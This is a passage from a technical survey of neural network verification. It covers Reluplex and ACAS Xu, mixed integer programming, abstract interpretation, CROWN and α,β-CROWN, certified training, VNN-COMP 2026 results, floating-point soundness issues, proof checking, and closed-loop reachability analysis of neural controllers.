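| Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 109.6 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23.0 |
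| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 7.8 |
| Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 3.5 |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 proved | 5.4 |
| Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 proved | 50.1 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 timeout | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 violated | 11.1 |
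| Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 proved | 27.7 |
| Intruder far away, different network: "clear of conflict" | 1 proved | 5.5 |

Of the 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and 5 in a timeout. But 35 of the counterexamples concern a single requirement, and the team later decided that the networks' behaviour in those cases was acceptable. The requirement was too strict there because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after a turn they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away.

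Larger input regions took much longer to verify. The requirement about an approaching intruder covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet and a narrow range of angles, and took about 11 minutes per network. The requirement that timed out covers every angle and the full range of distances and speeds. The robustness tests, which cover small regions around a single input, followed the same pattern. Proving that the advice does not change took 6 seconds when each input could vary by 0.01, about 22 minutes at 0.05, and about four hours at 0.1.

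Still, the search stayed far from the worst case. For the first requirement, Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits across 41 networks, and the maximum number of neurons split at the same time averaged 47 per network.

The program rounds its numbers, which weakens its proofs. Exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower, and a run can need millions of steps. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it if it grew too large, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

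The running times in the table are long out of date. The completed runs add up to about ten days, but *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) reports that a later tool, nnenum, could verify all the ACAS Xu benchmarks in under ten minutes on an ordinary laptop.

### Mixed integer programming

Engineers already had powerful commercial programs, such as Gurobi, for scheduling and logistics problems that mix continuous quantities with yes-or-no decisions. A ReLU fits this format. If its input z lies between l and u, its output h is given by

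0 ≤ h ≤ uδ and z ≤ h ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

where δ is either 0 or 1. With δ = 1 these conditions force h = z, and with δ = 0 they force h = 0. The solver first lets δ be any fraction between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. If the answer is not conclusive, it picks a δ and tries 0 and 1 separately.

The limits l and u can determine whether the solver has to branch. In the small example, with l = −1 and u = 1, the fractional version allows h₁ to be at most (x + 1)/2. This is the same line as before, so the solver can prove the property without branching. If an engineer instead chooses wide limits to be safe, such as −1,000 and 1,000, then h₁ can be as large as (x + 1,000)/2, and y can reach 1,000. The solver then has to branch, unless it finds tighter limits by itself.

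In an early test, Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with Gurobi and four general-purpose SMT solvers on eight simple problems involving ACAS Xu networks, with four hours allowed for each. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Gurobi solved three in about a second each and timed out on the rest, and no SMT solver solved more than two. The team's encoding for Gurobi used a single very large constant in place of tight limits, which may explain part of Reluplex's advantage.

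Tjeng and colleagues later computed the limits more carefully in a tool called MIPVerify. They began with intervals that were quick to compute, then solved linear programs for better limits only on neurons whose state the intervals left undecided. According to Urban and Miné, the tool found the nearest adversarial example 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. Its running time depended mainly on the number of unstable neurons, and much less on the total number.

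Mixed integer programming is complete and gives exact answers, but its running time can still grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons. Tjeng and colleagues applied it to networks with thousands of neurons.

### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation, by contrast, always finishes in reasonable time but sometimes can't prove a property that is true. In 2018, Gehr and colleagues in Vechev's group at ETH Zurich applied it to neural networks with AI², which passes a set of inputs through the network layer by layer. If everything in the resulting approximate set of outputs satisfies P, the property holds.

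The shape of the sets determines how much precision the analysis loses. Intervals take the least computation, while general polyhedra are precise but take a lot. AI² got good results with a compromise called a zonotope, which describes each neuron's value as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. Because neurons share unknowns, their dependence on a common input can cancel. In the small example, ReLU(x) always lies between x/2 and x/2 + ½, and ReLU(−x) between −x/2 and −x/2 + ½. Adding these bounds puts y between 0 and 1, which is its exact range.

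AI² took less than ten seconds on average to check whether networks that recognise handwritten digits, with up to 18,000 hidden neurons, were robust to brightened pixels. The largest of these networks was sixty times the size of an ACAS Xu network, but the properties differ too much to compare speeds directly.

The same group's DeepPoly keeps two linear bounds for each neuron, written in terms of the previous layer. To find a neuron's range, it substitutes these bounds backwards until only the network's inputs remain. For an unstable neuron, it uses the upper line from the small example and, as the lower line, either 0 or z, whichever gives the tighter approximation. Urban and Miné report that DeepPoly was often strictly more precise than the group's earlier zonotope method and generally faster. Unlike Reluplex, it also accounts for rounding errors. A version for graphics processors handled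 networks with up to 967,000 neurons.

These methods give up completeness. When DeepPoly fails to prove a property, the network may be unsafe or the bounds may be too loose, and more computing time won't show which.

One remedy is to cut the input region in half and analyse each half separately, because smaller regions give tighter bounds. Wang and colleagues built ReluVal on this idea, and on the ACAS Xu networks it was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex. Splitting works well on those networks because they have only five inputs, but an image has thousands of pixels, and halving the range of one pixel hardly tightens the bounds.

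### From CROWN to α,β-CROWN

CROWN, which appeared in 2018, works much like DeepPoly. It starts at the output and replaces each unstable neuron with a straight line, moving backwards until it has a linear bound a·x + c on the output. Finding the minimum of a linear function over a box is easy. If each input can vary by ε around x₀, the minimum is

a·x₀ + c − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …)

The calculation resembles the backward pass used in training, so it runs well on graphics processors. Solvers for linear programs do not.

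The upper line is the one from the small example. For the lower line, CROWN can use αz with any α from 0 to 1, since all these lines stay below the ReLU. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) searches for good values of α with gradient methods, which are also used to train networks. Every choice of α gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time without losing soundness.

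The braking network shows how much this can help, and where it stops helping. Suppose the task is to prove that the command f = ReLU(30 − d) − ReLU(29 − d) never exceeds 1 for distances d from 0 to 60 metres. Both neurons are unstable. With the upper line for the first and the lower line for the second, the bound is

f ≤ (60 − d)/2 − α(29 − d)

With α = 0, its maximum over d is 30, which is no better than intervals. With α = 1, it is 31. The best choice, α = ½, gives 15.5, which is still too far above the true maximum of 1 to be useful.

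This is where branch and bound comes in. The verifier splits the first neuron into its two cases and bounds each:

- If the neuron is inactive, f is zero minus something that is never negative, so f ≤ 0.
- If it is active, its output is exactly 30 − d. With α = 1 for the second neuron, f ≤ (30 − d) − (29 − d) = 1.

One split is therefore enough to prove the property. In general, the verifier keeps splitting unproved cases until none remain or it finds a counterexample.

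Xu and colleagues noticed that a naive version of this procedure can fail even after it has split every neuron. Suppose the verifier splits both braking neurons at once. One of the four cases has the first neuron inactive and the second active, which is impossible because it requires d to be at least 30 and at most 29. But plain bound propagation doesn't use these conditions, only the fact that d lies between 0 and 60. It computes f = d − 29, which can reach 31, so the verifier can never prove this case. To rule out such cases, Xu and colleagues called a slow linear programming solver, but only when necessary.

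Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to include the conditions in the bound itself. In the impossible case, d − 30 and 29 − d would both have to be zero or more. The verifier can add any non-negative multiples of them to the bound, and it remains valid for that case:

f ≤ (d − 29) + β₁(d − 30) + β₂(29 − d)

If β₂ = β₁ + 1, every d cancels and the right side equals −β₁. When β₁ = 0, the bound is already 0, which is enough. As β₁ grows, the bound falls without limit, which shows that no inputs fall in this case. The program optimises the β's and α's together on the graphics processor, and Wang and colleagues prove that the method is sound and complete. The tool built on it is α,β-CROWN.

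The method developed by Wang and colleagues is faster because it computes many quick bounds instead of a few slow ones. They compared it with BaBSR, an older method that solves a linear program for every case, on 100 robustness problems for a small image classifier, with a limit of one hour per problem. BaBSR examined about 1,000 cases per problem, took 2,368 seconds on average and timed out on 36% of the problems. The new method examined about 208,000 cases per problem, took 118 seconds on average and timed out on 3%. Some of this gain comes from using a graphics processor.

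In a different experiment, Wang and colleagues measured the verified accuracy achieved with each level of effort. Verified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves robust. One digit classifier misclassified 23.5% of the images, either outright or after an attack altered them, so no verifier could show a verified accuracy above 76.5%.

| Method | Verified accuracy | Time per image |
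|---|---|---|
| CROWN or DeepPoly, no branching | 1.0% | 0.1 seconds |
| Semidefinite programming, a tighter but costly relaxation | 43.4% | over 20 hours |
| β-CROWN with branch and bound | 70.5% | 21 seconds |

For the remaining 6% of images, neither the attack nor the verifier reached an answer. A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach one eventually, but in practice the user has to set a time limit, and if time runs out, the verifier returns "unknown" like any other.

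### Training a network so that it is easy to verify

The methods so far take the network as it is. Verified training, also called certified training, changes the network so that the bounds become tight enough to prove the property. Ordinary training lowers the loss, a measure of error, on the training examples. Adversarial training lowers it on the worst nearby input that an attack can find, which leaves open whether a stronger attack would find something worse. Verified training uses the worst output that the bounds allow. A common version mixes this with the ordinary loss:

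total loss = (1 − κ) × loss on the example + κ × loss on the worst case within the bounds

Here κ is a number between 0 and 1 that usually grows during training. Intervals are popular as bounds because computing them takes little more computation than running the network twice. The training program can compute how each weight affects the bounds, and it adjusts the weights to tighten them.

The small example shows why this can reduce accuracy. Suppose the network y = w(h₁ + h₂) must learn the absolute value of x, and the training program uses intervals to enforce a limit of 1.5. The interval bound is 2w, so w can be at most 0.75. At x = 1 the network then outputs 0.75 instead of 1. The original network, with w = 1, was more accurate and already satisfied the limit, but the interval bound of 2 was too loose to prove it. With linear bounds, which give a maximum of w, the training program could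 have kept w = 1.

Training with interval bounds can greatly reduce accuracy on real images. In 2018 Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind tried it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. A network they trained to be robust to changes of about 3% of the brightness range in every pixel classified only about half of the unaltered test images correctly, whereas ordinary networks get well over 90% right.

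The loss of accuracy is avoidable in principle. Urban and Miné describe a theorem by Baader and colleagues showing that a ReLU network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired while having almost exact interval bounds. But the theorem only shows that such networks exist, and training still has to produce one of a practical size.

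## Which verifiers work best, and how far can their answers be trusted?

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has run neural network verifiers from different groups on the same problems every year since 2020. Thirteen tools took part in 2026, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the results.

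### How the competition works

Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a set of related problems forms a benchmark. Tool builders, other researchers and companies such as Collins Aerospace propose the benchmarks. The networks use the ONNX file format and the properties use VNN-LIB. The organisers run the tools themselves on rented Amazon machines. Each team picks from a short list of machines of equal cost, such as one with 64 processor cores or one with fewer cores and a graphics processor.

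A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, and nothing for "unknown" or a timeout. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so guessing raises its score only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100 and no tool gets less than zero. A benchmark with 12 problems therefore counts as much as one with 1,080.

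Formal methods researchers run similar contests for other kinds of tools, such as software verifiers. Competitions make comparisons fairer because each team tunes its own tool, whereas researchers writing a paper usually run their rivals' tools themselves, perhaps with poor settings. However, a tuned tool may do worse on problems its makers have not prepared for, and Ladner and colleagues want less tuning in future. Competitions also help researchers find bugs, because they can compare the answers of tools that read the same files and look for contradictions. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) also lists common interfaces and a closer community among the aims.

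The shared format, VNN-LIB, has limited what people verify. Its first version could not express a property that relates a network's outputs to its inputs, so one benchmark uses networks with added connections that copy the inputs to the output. Others who wanted to verify a database index made of a tree of small networks trained a single larger network instead, because the tools could not handle the switch between branches. Version 2.0, released in 2026, can describe several networks at once and compare their outputs.

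### The 2026 results

The main part of the competition, the regular track, had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems in all, so a perfect score was 2,400.

| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
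| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, and it won the smaller extended track in 2026 with a perfect 600. It solved about 94% of the regular problems. Its team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, which may have helped, although it made some of them harder by removing problems that plain CROWN could already solve. Six of the nine people who wrote the competition report entered tools as well. The scoring scripts and result files are public, so outsiders can check the totals.

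Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model. Most of its techniques are known, including bound propagation, zonotopes and mixed integer programming, but its makers describe its branch-and-bound method as "maybe new". It solved only 56 fewer problems than α,β-CROWN, whose team has built on research going back to 2018. Bak's older verifier, nnenum, finished eleventh.

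### What machine learning groups contributed

Reluplex came out of the verification community, while CROWN and its main successors appeared at machine learning conferences. Huan Zhang, first author on the CROWN paper, now leads the α,β-CROWN team at the University of Illinois. Ladner and colleagues report that in both 2025 and 2026 the best tools combined linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. Marabou, Reluplex's successor, is in neither year's final rankings.

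Machine learning researchers and Vechev's program analysis group, which built DeepPoly, developed linear bounds at about the same time. But the machine learning researchers already had experience with the graphics processors and gradient methods that made such bounds fast to compute and tight. They also wrote their code as a library for PyTorch, a standard tool for building networks, which made it easier to support new kinds of layers.

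SuperSimple, a baseline verifier written by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, roughly shows how well these techniques work without branching. It first searches for a counterexample by attacking the network, then tries CROWN and its optimised version, and otherwise returns "unknown". It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. The gap in proofs would be smaller if benchmark designers had not removed some of the problems that CROWN solves easily.

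The branching these verifiers use comes partly from operations researchers, who developed branch and bound for integer programming. Verification researchers had also been splitting ReLUs into cases since Reluplex. α,β-CROWN still uses the commercial integer programming solver Gurobi for some smaller networks. NeuralSAT, which came second in the 2025 competition, borrows more from SMT solvers. When a combination of neuron states leads to a contradiction, it adds a logical rule that excludes that combination from the rest of the search. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) pairs this search with bounds on the network's output, as in branch and bound.

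### Large networks and small ones

The ACAS Xu networks, on which Reluplex ran for days, are now an easy test. The competition allows 116 seconds for each of 186 problems. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT solved all of them, many in a few seconds, and each reported 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

VGGNet16, an image classifier, is at the other extreme, with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The 18 problems for this network are to determine whether changes to an image can alter its label. The changes range from a single pixel to all 150,528 pixel values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18. The size of the input region matters more here than the size of the network, because a small region leaves few neurons unstable.

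Vision transformers are much harder to verify, because they multiply varying quantities together instead of only adding them up and passing them through ReLUs. The two in the competition have at most 76,000 parameters, about 1,800 times fewer than VGGNet16. Their designers deliberately gave them only two or three layers and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. They classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 problems, even though each pixel may change by at most 1/255 of the brightness range.

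Training a network to be verifiable doesn't always make verification fast either. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with recent methods and gave α,β-CROWN 10,000 images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000, and those timeouts alone took more than a month of computing time. Two small-image classifiers were tested with changes of about 3% in every pixel. The better one got 58% of unaltered images right, and the verifier proved 35% both correct and robust. The 2018 classifier in the previous section got about half right.

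Language models are largely absent from the benchmarks. The closest benchmark, safeNLP, uses sentences such as a user's question about whether a chatbot is human. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons classifies them. The verifiers check only the small network. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the benchmark's 1,080 problems and found counterexamples to the other 662.

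Only 7 of the competition's 30 benchmarks across both tracks concern controllers, and three of those are classified by name alone. At least 10 concern the robustness of image networks. The controller benchmarks contain 488 of the 3,618 problems, and three of the seven use ACAS Xu. Those with descriptions have only two to six inputs, and the best tools solved every problem in them. Two also build the system's motion into the network that the tool verifies. One of these tests whether a controller keeps a quadrotor, a small four-rotor aircraft, stable, and only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved anything on it.

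### When the tools are wrong

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that verifiers support a reported violation with a counterexample, but most give no evidence when they report that a property holds. Leading tools have more than 20,000 lines of code, so bugs are inevitable. As early as 2017, contradictory results from different verifiers had exposed some bugs.

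A penalty in the 2026 table can mean either a wrong answer or a missing or invalid counterexample. Agate's 955 penalties come largely from faulty output, which its developer, David Shriver, blames on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. On safeNLP it received 661 penalties, almost exactly the number of real violations there, so it had probably found the violations but recorded them incorrectly. NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties on the same benchmark and the other 8 on SoundnessBench. If it had returned "unknown" in all 94 cases, it would have finished third instead of fourth.

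SoundnessBench tests for false proofs. Its designers planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks struggle to find, so an unsound tool may declare the property proved. α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, found 45 counterexamples but received its only penalty of the year on it. Vibecheck found 39 without a penalty. Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, turns 100 logic puzzles with known answers into networks.

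The correct answers to most benchmarks are unknown. If tools disagree, the organisers accept the proof unless the tool reporting a violation produces a valid counterexample. A tool is therefore not penalised for a false proof if nobody finds a counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, including the 77 that α,β-CROWN could not solve. ACT may have a better method for transformers, or some of those proofs may be false. The benchmark's designers had removed images on which an attack succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools.

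A tool can score well without proving anything, as SobolBox did. It samples the network, searches for its highest and lowest outputs, and reports that the property holds if the range it has found is acceptable. Its developer, Sarthak Das, calls these answers unsound. SobolBox still earned credit for 204 of them and received two penalties in the whole track. It got full marks on one benchmark about an aircraft taxiing controller. The score therefore measures how often a tool's answers survive a challenge, which is useful evidence but weaker than a proof.

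The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. Because computers round numbers, earlier rules accepted a counterexample that fell short of violating the property by a small tolerance. Two opposite answers could therefore both be accepted. For example, the small network from the previous section computes the absolute value of x between −1 and 1, so the property that its output stays below 1.00005 is true, since the maximum is 1. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, x = 1 counts as a violation.

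Since 2026, the input must meet the specification exactly, and the organisers compute the output with a fixed version of a standard program. If that output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that reported the violation still gets its points, but the organisers no longer penalise tools that proved the property. They acknowledge that this doesn't settle every borderline case, because the standard program rounds too.

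### Proofs about real numbers and code that rounds

Rounding is also a problem outside competitions. Most verifiers treat the network as a function on real numbers, while the computer in the car or aircraft uses floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. Suppose someone changes the braking network from the first section by subtracting this term from its output:

ReLU(1 − [(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000])

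In exact arithmetic the square bracket equals 1, so the term is zero and the proof of full braking at short range still holds. But the 32-bit numbers that networks commonly use have only about seven reliable digits, so 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. The bracket becomes 0, the term becomes 1, and the car doesn't brake. A computer that subtracts the two large numbers first gets the right answer. The same network could therefore pass its tests on one machine and fail on another.

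Such failures can also occur in networks that nobody has tampered with. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard trained networks to recognise digits and small colour images, then constructed images that the networks misclassified despite a verifier's guarantee of robustness. By altering the network as well, they also made CROWN give wrong answers.

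*No Soundness in the Real World* extends the attack to verifiers that account for their own rounding errors. Such a verifier can correctly bound a network's exact output, but the deployed program's output may still fall outside those bounds because it depends on the order and precision of the program's operations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that detect this order and precision and change their behaviour in response, much as the altered braking network does. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. The danger is remote for a network trained in-house, but a buyer who gets both a network and its proof from an untrusted supplier should take it seriously.

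One remedy is to verify the program instead of the mathematical function. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 test problems in plain C, with rounding included, and uses them to evaluate eight software verifiers. Its largest networks have 170,000 parameters, far fewer than VGGNet16. Jia and Rinard suggest avoiding the problem by using networks that compute with whole numbers. PyRAT, one of the leading competition tools, accounts for floating-point rounding, but its developers claim this only for calculations on an ordinary processor, not a graphics processor.

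### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier with 20,000 lines of code is hard to trust, but it can output a proof of its answer for a much simpler program to check. SAT and SMT solvers often do this. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added proof production to Marabou and knew of no earlier neural network verifier that could produce proofs.

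Marabou splits a problem into cases, and its proof is a tree with the same cases. Each branch ends with a list of multipliers, one for each equation. The checker multiplies the equations by these numbers, adds them up and confirms that the result is impossible. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

The absolute-value network shows how this works. To prove that its output y never exceeds 1.5, Marabou would look for an x between −1 and 1 that makes y at least 1.5, say. In the case where x is positive, the second neuron's output f₂ is zero and the first neuron gives these equations:

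b₁ = x, f₁ = b₁, y = f₁ + f₂

With a multiplier of 1 for each, they add up to y = x + f₂. Since x is at most 1 and f₂ is 0, y is at most 1, which contradicts the requirement that y be at least 1.5. The checker then does the same for negative x. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers or chose the cases.

Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 ACAS Xu problems, 113 of which Marabou reported as proved. Writing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them took less time than solving the problems. The checker accepted 97 of the 113 proofs completely. In the other 16, it rejected a total of 77 branches, out of more than 1.46 million in the whole experiment. A slower but more exact SMT solver confirmed Marabou's answer on all 77, taking under 20 seconds for each. So the answers were right, but some of the proofs contained errors, probably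 because of rounding.

This low overhead comes with restrictions. The team had to turn off some of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds, and the proof did not cover Marabou's initial simplification of the problem. Proofs can also become very large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents methods for removing unnecessary parts, the best of which made proofs 37–82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30–88%.

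Many verifiers save time by analysing a simpler network whose possible outputs include all those of the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a two-part proof for such verifiers, showing that the simpler network meets the specification and that it covers all the original's possible outputs. This is still work in progress.

The checker may have bugs too. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues therefore used Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving things about them, to write a new checker for Marabou's proofs and prove that it is correct. *TorchLean* (2026) uses the proof assistant Lean, which accepts a theorem only if every step follows from its rules. Outside solvers can do the computationally heavy search and produce a certificate, which Lean then checks. TorchLean also supports CROWN bounds, which brings this approach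 closer to the fastest verifiers.

VNN-COMP does not yet require tools to supply proofs, though Ladner and colleagues call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal. For now, a tool can win without giving evidence for any property it reports as proved.

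## Does verifying the network make the controlled system safe?

One requirement that Katz and colleagues proved for ACAS Xu networks is that they never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and approaching. Both aircraft fly at more than 950 feet per second in this situation, so they meet in less than a second. The sharpest turn the system can advise moves the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time, and passing within 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. If the two aircraft are at the same altitude, a near mid-air collision happens even though the networks give the right advice.

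An analysis has to follow the whole encounter to rule out near-collisions, because each piece of advice changes the flight path, which affects the next piece of advice.

### The ACAS Xu prototype in closed loop

Bak and Tran did this in 2022 for the early prototype networks, under assumptions that favour the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows all advice exactly and immediately. An encounter starts with the two aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, outside the system's range. It counts as unsafe if they come within 500 feet of each other with no vertical separation.

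The method works backwards from the near-collisions:

1. Divide all possible near-collisions into 1,267,200 groups by position, speed, heading, last advice and whether the vertical gap is closing.
2. For each group, compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those earlier states, and discard the states where they would have given different advice.
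4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, that group of near-collisions can't happen. If one lies outside the system's range, a complete encounter leads to a near-collision.

Step 3 would normally involve infinitely many states, so Bak and Tran changed the system to round positions, speeds and angles before passing them to a network. That leaves a finite number of inputs, and the program can run the network on each one, however large the network is. A proof applies only to the system with rounding, but they replayed each counterexample on the original networks and used finer rounding if it did not occur there.

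They set out to prove safety for the full range of speeds. Instead, the program usually found a near-collision in under a minute, and the original networks had them too. These are four of the encounters:

| Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the aircraft is too slow to get clear |
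| 114 | 1,100 | The aircraft is already clear of the intruder's path, and the system turns it back |
| 964 | 1,198 | The system keeps advising right turns in the last seconds, when stopping would probably have avoided the intruder |
| 111 | 390 | The advice switches from weak left to strong right shortly before the near-collision |

The second case is the most worrying. If the aircraft had flown straight, it would have passed about 4,250 feet from the intruder, but following the system's advice brought it within 254 feet. Engineers often judge collision avoidance systems by comparing the number of near-collisions in simulation with and without the system. As Bak and Tran point out, a system can do well on this measure and still cause some near-collisions. In the fourth case, the advice switched as the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft. The intruder's direction from the aircraft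 hardly changed, but the angle given to the network jumped from −180 to 180 degrees.

Random simulation finds some of these failures but misses the more extreme ones. Simulated encounters at equal altitude produced an average of 17 near-collisions per 1.5 million encounters. Those with a closing vertical gap produced about one per 21 million. In 150 million simulations of this second type, no near-collision involved an own speed above 343 feet per second, but the third encounter in the table had an own speed of 964 feet per second.

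Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the aircraft's own speed is 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. However, the analysis checks for near-collisions only once a second, so two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second can enter and leave the 500-foot zone between checks. They mention enlarging the sets, a standard way to cover the time between checks, but did not do it.

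### Computing where a system can go

Most tools work forwards. Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the system can reach:

1. Enclose the starting states in a set.
2. Bound the network's output over that set, using the methods of a neural network verifier.
3. Push the states and outputs through the equations of motion. This gives a set for the next controller update and another for all the moments in between.
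4. If either set touches an unsafe state, stop without a proof. Otherwise, repeat from the new set.

The analysis usually runs to a fixed time limit. Kresse and colleagues also stop if the new set lies entirely inside the previous one, because the system can then never leave that previous set, so the proof holds for unlimited time.

Each enclosure is a little too large, and the next step starts from it, so the error can grow quickly. Suppose a car is up to 1 metre to either side of the centre of its lane. Its offset is x, and once a second a network shifts it by

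u = ReLU(−x/2) − ReLU(x/2)

The network's output u equals −x/2, so the car's offset x halves every second. Interval analysis uses only the separate ranges of x, from −1 to 1, and u, from −0.5 to 0.5, so the new offset x + u could be as large as 1.5. That would require the car to be at one edge of its range and steer further out, which the network never does. Linear bounds keep some of the connection between u and x. They show that u is within 0.25 of −x/2, so the new offset is at most 0.75.

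| Seconds | True largest offset | Linear bounds | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 m | 1 m | 1 m |
| 1 | 0.5 m | 0.75 m | 1.5 m |
| 2 | 0.25 m | 0.56 m | 2.25 m |
| 5 | 0.03 m | 0.24 m | 7.6 m |
| 10 | 0.001 m | 0.06 m | 58 m |

If the edge of the lane is 1.8 metres from the centre, the interval method fails after two seconds, even though the car is never more than a metre from the centre. Splitting the starting set at x = 0 solves the problem here, because each neuron then stays in one state and the linear bounds are exact.

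Tools differ mainly in how they track the connection between state and action. Tran and Xiang (2020) explain in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* that Verisig rewrites a network with smooth activation functions as a hybrid system, which mixes continuous motion with sudden switches, so that an existing tool, Flow*, can analyse the whole loop. NNV uses star sets, which describe a region by linear constraints on shared unknowns. For a ReLU controller and linear motion, these can give the exact reachable set, but the number of star sets can grow exponentially. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which are like ordinary zonotopes but can have curved edges. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and follows the motion with Taylor models, each a polynomial plus an interval for the error.

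### What the tools could prove in 2026

The yearly ARCH-COMP comparison has a category for systems with neural network controllers, and it deliberately does not rank the tools. The latest results, in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), cover four tools: CORA, JuliaReach, immrax and CROWN-Reach, which combines the bounds of α,β-CROWN with Taylor models. The organisers kept the 12 benchmarks from 2025 because several remain open. The controllers have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, so they are far smaller than many networks that verifiers can handle when they check the network alone.

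| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | proved, 3 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Robot navigation, robustly trained | proved, 2 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 8 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | proved, 7 min | proved, 2 min | not proved |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 s | proved, 58 min | not proved |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | not proved | proved, 67 s | proved, 14 min |
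| Airplane | violated | violated | violated |
| Cart balancing a pole | proved for a smaller starting set, 4 min | not proved | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | not proved | not proved | not proved |

The outcomes are almost the same as in 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some tasks. The cart is difficult because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering ten seconds takes 500 rounds of enclosure. In the docking task, the speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. Simulated runs look stable, but CORA's enclosure grows until it is useless. Training can make a controller much easier to verify. CORA verified the robustly trained navigation controller about 180 times faster than the other one.

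immrax reported on five tasks, and it assumes that the controller acts continuously rather than at intervals. On a single pendulum it found a violation under this assumption, while the other three tools proved the property for a controller that updates every 0.05 seconds. Both results can be right, since they are about different systems.

VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises climbs and descents, shows how much a verdict can depend on the benchmark's assumptions. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder, descending towards it at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. Every second, one of nine small networks, selected by the previous advisory, gives new advice. The tools must show that the height difference stays above 100 feet for ten seconds. At 19.5 feet per second, they proved this in under half a second. At 22.5, the property holds if the pilot always picks the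 middle of the allowed accelerations but fails if the pilot picks the worst.

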